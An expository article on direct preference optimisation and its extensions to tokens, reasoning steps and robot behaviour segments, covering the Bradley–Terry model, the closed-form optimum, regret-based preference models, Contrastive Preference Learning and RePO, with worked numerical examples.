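# Direct preference optimisation on steps and segments of a generated sequence

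## Comparing whole outputs: the preference loss and its reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model, usually a language model, on pairs of outputs in which a judge has marked one as better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach a goal that developers had previously pursued with reinforcement learning. The method became popular, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the language models trained with it.

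The original method compares complete answers. Researchers have since applied the same loss, or close variants, to parts of an output: a stretch of robot behaviour, a token (the word or word fragment a language model produces at each step), a line of reasoning, a few turns of conversation, a single denoising update in an image generator, or a few seconds of video. These methods reuse the original's algebra, and several of their difficulties arise where that algebra depends on the output being complete.

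### One pair, one label

Suppose three pens cost £2 and the prompt asks for the price of twelve. One answer reads, "Twelve pens make four packs of three. Four packs at £2 come to £8." Another reads, "Three goes into twelve four times. Each group of three costs £2. Four times two is six, so the pens cost £6." A human rater, a second model or an automatic checker marks the first as better. The label records only that preference, not how much better the first answer is or where the second went wrong.

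Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise, and it takes the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and the chance of winning depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

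Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If one leads by 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. Real labels may not follow this curve, and whether they do is a harder question when the labels concern single steps.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the score, and a different zero point for each prompt would fit the labels equally well. The derivation of DPO depends on this freedom.

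### Reward minus distance

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the labels. They choose its parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, which is logistic regression on score differences. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

Left to itself, that second stage goes wrong. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those in the comparison data, and a language model that climbs its scores without restraint soon produces answers of other kinds, or collapses onto a few that happen to score highly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the model in training, called the policy $\pi$, for moving away from it:

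$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the best policy nearer the reference.

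RLHF pursues this objective by repeatedly sampling answers from the policy, scoring them and adjusting the policy, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This requires training more than one large model and generating text throughout the run. Starting from the objective's exact solution, Rafailov and colleagues removed both the reward model and the sampling loop.

### The best policy in closed form

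Fix one prompt. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - r(x,y)/\beta\big].$$

Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the last two terms merge into minus the logarithm of a single product, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. That expression is positive for every answer and would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. It sums instead to

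$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the normalising constant, also called the partition function. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimise the KL divergence. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

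The optimum is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability, but the probability of a long text can be so small that it hardly differs from zero in practice.

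A toy case with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$ makes the formula concrete:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.768 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.232 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.154$. C has the highest reward but ends up slightly less likely than B, because it started from a lower probability.

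### Why the normalising constant drops out

The formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for a known best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is easy to compute for any model that reports the probability of a text. The second is hopeless in practice, since $Z(x)$ runs over every answer the model could give. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. For two answers to one prompt, the same unknown number appears in both rewards, and subtraction removes it:

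$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The table shows this. Every log-ratio is 0.768 ($\log 2.154$) below the true reward, so the difference between any two log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards.

The $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel only if both answers follow the same prompt. If one answer followed $x_1$ and the other $x_2$, the difference $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$ would remain, and nobody could compute it. Whole answers meet this requirement easily because raters already compare answers to the same question. Two steps from the middle of different answers do not meet it, because the text before each step acts as its prompt, and that text differs.

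Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios rules none of them out, provided the reference gives every answer some probability. Rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant predict the same labels and lead to the same best policy, and each such family contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. In the toy case, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and −0.768, 0.232, 1.232 belong to the same family, and DPO uses the second set. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning. Answer A's score of −0.768 is lower than the scores of B and C, which shows that A is worse than they are but not that it is bad.

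### The loss, with numbers

Put the reward difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its parameters), and choose $\theta$ so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

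Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is called the implicit reward. It is computed from the policy and the reference model, without a separate reward network. The loss for each pair requires only four log-probabilities, two from each model, and training proceeds as in ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs.

Return to the pens, with invented but plausible values partway through training:

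| | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (£8) | −20.0 | −17.0 | +3.0 |
| Wrong answer (£6) | −18.0 | −22.0 | −4.0 |

The margin, or the difference between the log-ratios, is 3.0 − (−4.0) = 7.0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.4, and the number inside σ is their difference, 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.668, the loss for this pair is −log 0.668, or about 0.403. At the start of training, the policy was identical to the reference, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.693.

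Zhao describes the margin as reference-corrected log odds. In this example, the reference gives the wrong answer a log probability 2.0 higher than the correct one, while the policy gives the correct answer a log probability 5.0 higher. The margin of 7.0 measures the change between the two models, so an ordering that the reference already had does not add to it.

The choice of reference therefore matters. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the answers in the comparison data, usually one already fine-tuned on good examples. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune another on the preferred answers alone and use it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the model that generated the data.

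### What each update does

Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the probabilities that the policy in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_w - \nabla_\theta \log p_l\big)\Big].$$

(In an appendix to the original paper, the two rewards inside σ appear in the opposite order; the order here, from the main text, is correct.) Training moves against this gradient, so the bracket on the right raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to the bracket.

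It does contribute to the factor in front, which scales the update. That factor is the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would win. It was 0.5 for the pens at the start of training and has fallen to 0.332 at the values in the table. A pair with the margin reversed, at −7.0, would get 0.668. Pairs in the wrong order therefore receive large updates, and pairs that the policy already separates widely receive almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate under a simpler method without this weighting.

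The 2023 DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than today's. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. These results explain why so many developers were willing to drop the reinforcement-learning loop.

A weakness of the loss is that it constrains only the margin. Suppose training had lowered the log-probability of the correct answer about the pens from −20.0 to −21.0, and that of the wrong one from −18.0 to −26.0. The log-ratios would be −1.0 and −8.0, so the margin would still be 7.0 and the loss still 0.403, but the policy would now be less likely than the reference to write the correct answer. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which the rejected answer's probability approaches zero and the loss approaches its minimum whatever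 happens to the preferred answer. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability taken from the two answers goes to texts outside the pair.

A falling DPO loss is poor evidence that the preferred answers have become more likely. For example, *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports runs in which, late in training, the implicit reward of preferred answers stopped growing while that of rejected answers fell steeply. The paper concludes that DPO is insufficient for reasoning tasks, where an answer is simply right or wrong. The reward curves alone do not support that conclusion, because a model can give less probability to one wording of a correct solution and still solve as many problems by wording the solution differently.

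### A warning about β

Papers differ in where they put β. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) weight the KL penalty by $1/\beta$. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, so a larger β lets the policy move further from the reference, whereas in DPO it keeps the policy closer. A value of 0.1 in one notation corresponds to 10 in the other, so it is safest to check whether β multiplies or divides the KL term in a paper's objective.

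The code in the original DPO paper calls β a temperature, while a caption in Zhao's monograph calls it an inverse temperature. Both names fit, because β divides the reward in the closed-form optimum, as a temperature would, and multiplies the margin in the loss, as an inverse temperature would. β is unrelated to the sampling temperature that a user sets when generating text.

### An answer is a sum of tokens

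Up to this point an answer has been a single object with a single probability. A language model, however, writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before their own derivation of the loss, and the log-ratio becomes a sum as well:

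$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

The wrong answer about the pens had a log-ratio of −4.0. Suppose its three sentences contributed −1.5, −1.0 and −1.5. The first two are true, and the third contains the mistake. A policy that had left the true sentences alone and lowered the third by the full 4.0 would have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the total. In the gradient, every token of the rejected answer gets the same multiplier, β times the weight described above, which is about 0.033 here. The update therefore pushes down the true statement "Three goes into twelve four times" along with the false one, "four times two is six".

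Penalising a whole output does little harm when it is three sentences long. But in a twenty-step proof with an error at step fifteen, training lowers the probability of fourteen correct steps because of one wrong one. When Lai and colleagues proposed a stepwise version of DPO in 2024, they said that rejecting a whole solution may penalise the correct steps before the error. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) repeats this diagnosis and notes that DPO does well on chat benchmarks but less well on long mathematical problems.

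How much harm this does depends on the data. If both answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens add equal amounts to both sums and have no effect on the margin or the gradient. If the wrong answer had also opened with "Twelve pens make four packs of three", the update would not have pushed against that sentence. The harm comes from sound steps that are worded differently in the two answers, and from anything sound that follows the error. Some of it averages out over a large dataset, because sound steps also appear in preferred answers, where training makes them more likely, while mistakes mostly do not. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the original derivation treats the whole response as one choice, but they find that a model trained this way still learns some credit assignment, which means working out which tokens made the response better or worse.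 However, it has to infer from many whole-answer labels what a single label on the faulty step would have supplied directly.

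## Segments of robot behaviour: return or regret

Researchers compared parts of a robot's behaviour years before they compared parts of a language model's answer. A robot's full run can be long, with good and bad moments that are hard to weigh against each other, but most people can watch two short clips and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017, following the two stages of RLHF with pairs of clips instead of pairs of answers.

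At each time $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$ (for example, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The state corresponds to a language model's prompt and the text so far. A segment $\tau$ is a run of consecutive states and actions, shorter than the whole task.

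Learning from the labels requires an assumption about what people score when they watch a segment. Most early work took it to be the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment, and put that sum into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t r(s_t^-,a_t^-)\Big).$$

### Same return, different prospects

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of what is wrong with assuming that preferences depend only on partial return. An agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it makes two good moves towards the goal, and in another, two bad ones. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula gives each an equal chance of being preferred, although anyone who can see the goal would pick the good moves.

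The second example is worse for partial return. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the impact. In the other, a car starts on course for the wall but escapes with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, while the crash has not happened yet, so the clip of the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret adds up the shortfalls:

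$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each partial return with minus the regret. If each action has only one possible outcome, the intermediate values cancel, and the regret of a $k$-step segment is $V^*(s_0) - \big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k)\big]$. Suppose both grid clips start five steps from the goal, so $V^*(s_0) = -5$. Two steps towards the goal earn a total reward of −2 and end in a state with value −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away earn the same reward but end in a state with value −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The probability of preferring the clip with the good moves is now σ(4), or about 98%.

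Apart from sign, this formula differs from partial return only by the values of the first and last states. If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, those values make no difference and the two models predict the same preferences. The distinction didn't matter for the original DPO because complete answers to one prompt meet both conditions, but clips from the middle of a task usually don't.

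### What the labels can reveal

Regret labels also carry information that partial-return labels lack. Adding 2 to every reward on the grid makes each step earn +1 instead of −1, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal and wander for ever. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the partial-return model predicts the same labels as before. However many of these labels we collect, they can't distinguish a task of reaching the goal from a task of avoiding it. Shifting rewards by a constant is harmless in DPO, but here it changes the best policy because the constant applies to each step and the agent can choose how many steps to take.

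Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels, covering every pair of segments, determine which policies are optimal. They also prove that partial-return labels can fail to do so, even for tasks where every run has the same length. One of their counterexamples offers a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A labeller who always prefers the segment with the higher return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so the labels are the same whether or not the gamble is worth taking. Under the regret model, both the winning and losing segments beat the safe one when the prize is 11, and both lose to it when the prize is 9.

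It is odd to expect people to choose a clip of a lost bet over a clip of a cautious choice. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that the instructions and the interface influence which one they judge.

### Which model fits people better

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns \$50, hitting a sheep loses \$50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from workers who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

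Each model's score was its average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice) on labels held out from fitting. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the actual choice. Regret fits modestly better, but much of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

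The difference mattered more when there were few labels to learn from. When the researchers split the preferences into small sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually did slightly better. In a further test on 100 randomly generated grids, each model learned from labels it had produced itself, and the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size.

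All the human evidence comes from one simple game whose rewards the workers had just learned, and people who must guess what a robot is for may behave differently. However, two design choices worked against regret. The researchers made optimal moves hard to spot, which strains the regret model's assumption that people recognise them, and they collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model's policies did worse than random moves.

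### Turning regret into a policy

Regret is difficult to use because computing $V^*$ for a candidate reward requires solving the whole task under that reward, and the candidate changes throughout training. Knox and colleagues used approximations, with rewards built from six features. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids both the reward and its value function.

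They start from a standard objective called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. The second term is a bonus for spreading the policy's probability over several actions, and $\alpha$ sets its size. $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO, and replacing $\log \pi$ with the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi}{\mu}$, for a reference distribution $\mu$, turns the bonus into DPO's KL penalty.

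Within one state, the best policy has the same form as DPO's closed-form optimum, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward and no reference. It is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Under this objective the value of the state turns out to be $V^*(s) = \alpha \log Z(s)$. Substituting gives $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\alpha}$, and taking logarithms gives

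$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The advantage that the regret model needs is therefore just the log-probability of the action under the best policy, times $\alpha$. Put this into the regret model, replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)\Big].$$

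In the paper's main robot experiments, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is minus the squared distance between the policy's intended action and the action in the clip, so the loss compares how closely the policy would imitate each clip. If the squared errors total 20 on the preferred clip and 30 on the rejected one, then at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the input to σ is 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1, and the loss is 0.313. Training lowers the loss by making the policy imitate the preferred clip more closely than the rejected one.

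CPL can compare clips that start in different states, whereas DPO needs a shared prompt. This works because regret already subtracts $V^*(s) = \alpha \log Z(s)$ at every step, which leaves no unknown term. But if people judge clips by partial return instead of regret, the values of the first and last states return to the comparison, and the log-probabilities alone no longer give the right answer.

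With a reference distribution, each $\log \pi_\theta$ in the loss becomes $\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}$. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) builds on the reference version for robot control. It adds a safe or unsafe label to each segment, because a segment can be preferred for its reward and still show dangerous behaviour. It then makes safety a constraint on the preference objective.

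### Unlimited labels and finite ones

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited labels that follow the regret model. The reason is simplest to see with two segments that are identical except for their last action. To predict the labels correctly, the trained policy must reproduce the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities under the optimal policy. If it does so for every pair of actions in a state, its probabilities there can differ from the optimal policy's only by a common factor. That factor must be 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

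They also prove that, whatever the amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This guarantee is weak because every policy is optimal for the reward $\alpha \log \pi$.

Real datasets leave most actions untried. Hejna and colleagues illustrate the problem with one state and three actions. The labels compare only the first two actions, and each wins half the time. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these labels perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes an action that nobody has judged. DPO's loss has the same weakness because it also constrains only a margin. For a robot, the untried action may lead to states that the data do not cover.

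Their remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss per label is 0.881 for the policy that keeps to the judged actions and 1.426 for the policy that favours the unknown action. Without $\lambda$, both losses would be 0.693. The change increases the loss when the policy takes probability away from both segments at once, so the policy stays closer to the recorded behaviour. However, the loss no longer matches the regret model exactly, and the recovery theorem covers only the version without $\lambda$.

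### Robot arms in simulation

The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. The researchers ran mediocre policies, with success rates between about 16% and 60%, and cut the resulting behaviour into segments of 64 steps. For the regret labels, they estimated $V^*$ using a separate policy trained to complete the tasks every time. Each sparse dataset had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. Each dense dataset had 2,500 segments and a comparison for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in total.

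The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward from the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers also tested supervised fine-tuning on the preferred segments, and PPO, which received 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

When the policies received the exact state of the simulation, CPL beat the earlier methods on 5 of the 6 tasks. The paper's results section reports this count for sparse comparisons and even better results for dense ones, but its introduction reports the same count for dense comparisons. When the policies received only 64-by-64-pixel images, CPL with dense comparisons beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one, while with sparse comparisons the two performed about equally. In training from images, CPL took 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million, because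 CPL trains one network and P-IQL needs several.

The number of comparisons per segment had a large effect. With the number of segments fixed at 5,000, more comparisons improved CPL on every task except one, while P-IQL gained less and sometimes got worse. People can't label millions of pairs as easily as a program can.

The regret model generated the labels in these experiments, so the results can't show whether people judge segments by regret. Hejna and colleagues argue that this did not handicap P-IQL, since a reward equal to the optimal advantage leads to the same best policy and is easier to learn from. The experiments therefore mostly compare two ways of optimising. The reported scores are the peaks of averaged learning curves. Using them assumes that a developer knows when to stop training, and supervised methods such as CPL overfit easily.

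Different ways of estimating the advantage should agree in theory, but they did not in practice. One method estimated the advantage from the trained expert's log-probabilities, using the identity on which CPL is based. That identity is exact for an optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

### Labels from people, and clips of unequal length

A smaller test used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. There were only 100 or 500 labels for each dataset, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two whole clips a person would choose, and then used its predictions to label many more pairs. Preference Transformer, the other rival here, learns a reward with a transformer network before applying implicit Q-learning. Higher scores are better:

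| Dataset | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did much worse than both rivals on the second dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the dataset's labels may not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. If it is right, CPL depends heavily on the labeller, since a rival that does not use the identity lost far less.

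The two segments must also have the same length. Knox and colleagues assume this outright, and it is particularly important for CPL. Suppose that two actions are equally good at every step, so that the best policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Each step then adds log 0.5, or −0.693, to the segment's sum, even though neither action is a mistake. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a flawless clip would lose two times in three to another flawless clip that is ten steps shorter. Robot recordings are easy to cut into equal pieces, but sentences and reasoning steps rarely have equal lengths. A reference distribution helps, because log-ratios can be positive as well as negative, but length can still have an effect.

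CPL also requires the labeller's discount factor, which people could hardly report, and long segments use a lot of memory.

### Regret for language models

In 2023 Hejna and colleagues named multi-turn dialogue as a promising use for CPL, but knew of no suitable dataset. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the regret model to text. CPL's advantage assumes optimal behaviour after the judged step, whereas Kim and colleagues assume that the model that wrote the text, the behaviour policy $\mu$, also continues it. Their regret is $V^*(s) - Q^\mu(s,a)$, the best value available minus the value of taking this step and then continuing as $\mu$ would. The idea comes from Cho and colleagues (2025), who argued that ignoring the source of the data can lead to poor policies.

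They prove that this regret splits into a term for the step itself and a term for the future. The first is the familiar log-ratio, and the second is the total KL divergence of $\mu$ from the optimal policy over the rest of the text. Computing the second would require many rollouts (sampled continuations to the end), so their method, RePO, uses the single continuation in the data. For step $y_t$ of an answer with $T$ steps, the score, which is minus the estimated regret, is

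$$\alpha\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t+l} \mid x, y_{<t+l})}{\mu(y_{t+l} \mid x, y_{<t+l})}\Big].$$

The added average is low when the policy being trained is unlikely to continue as the data did. A step therefore loses credit if it precedes a continuation that the policy has learned to avoid. If the probabilities from $\mu$ are unavailable, a simpler variant sets the probability of the observed text under $\mu$ to 1, and the average becomes the mean log-probability of the remaining steps.

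Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 80.5% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained with RePO and 77.3% when trained with DPO. But with the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, scored higher than RePO on all five mathematical tests, and DPO scored higher than RePO on one of them.

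The size of the gain over DPO is also uncertain. On MATH, a set of harder problems, RePO scores 65.5% with the larger model in both the paper's main comparison and a later experiment. DPO scores 56.7% in the first and 63.7% in the second, so RePO's advantage is either about nine points or about two.

In that later experiment, the most interesting one for partial outputs, the researchers cut between 16 and 80 tokens from the end of correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. With 30,000 such pairs, the smaller DPO model rose from 72.6% to 77.7% on GSM8K, while RePO barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO already has the preference for complete solutions that DPO must learn from examples. They motivate the method by how people judge unfinished reasoning, but these pairs were labelled by a rule, the other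 mathematical pairs by correctness, and the general preference data were synthetic. Nobody has yet asked people to compare reasoning steps and tested which preference model predicts their choices, as Knox and colleagues did with segments of the delivery van's behaviour.

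## Tokens: what a log-ratio over part of an answer measures

DPO's loss adds up one log-ratio per token and uses only the total. In the original derivation, β times the total for a whole answer equals the answer's reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. The derivation does not explain what the log-ratio of a single token measures, or the sum over several tokens, and applying the loss to part of an answer requires knowing this. Rafailov and colleagues worked it out in *From r to Q* by deriving DPO again, one token at a time.

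### The value of a prefix

Their setting is like the robot's, but with text instead of movement. The state $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far, and the action $a_t$ adds one token to give $s_{t+1}$. This transition is deterministic, unlike those in a conversation, where another person replies between the model's turns. Each token may have a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, though in ordinary RLHF the reward model gives a score only at the last token.

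The objective is still reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, but the penalty now applies at each token. The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward, after subtracting the penalty, that a model can achieve from the prefix $s$ to the end of the answer. It is zero for a finished answer.

Consider the choice of a single token. Token $a$ earns $r(s,a)$ at once and leads to a new prefix $s'$ worth $V^*(s')$, so it is an option with a reward of $r(s,a)+V^*(s')$. DPO's closed-form optimum covers exactly this kind of choice, with tokens as the options instead of answers:

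$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a)+V^*(s'))/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a)+V^*(s'))/\beta}.$$

At the optimum, the penalised reward equals $\beta \log Z$, as the derivation for whole answers implied. So $V^*(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$. Taking logarithms of the first formula and multiplying by β then gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

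A token's log-ratio multiplied by β therefore equals the token's reward plus the change it makes to the expected value of the rest of the answer. A token with no reward of its own can still have a large log-ratio if it makes the rest of the answer likely to go much better or worse. In work on robots, Hejna and colleagues used the same quantity, the optimal advantage, without a reference model.

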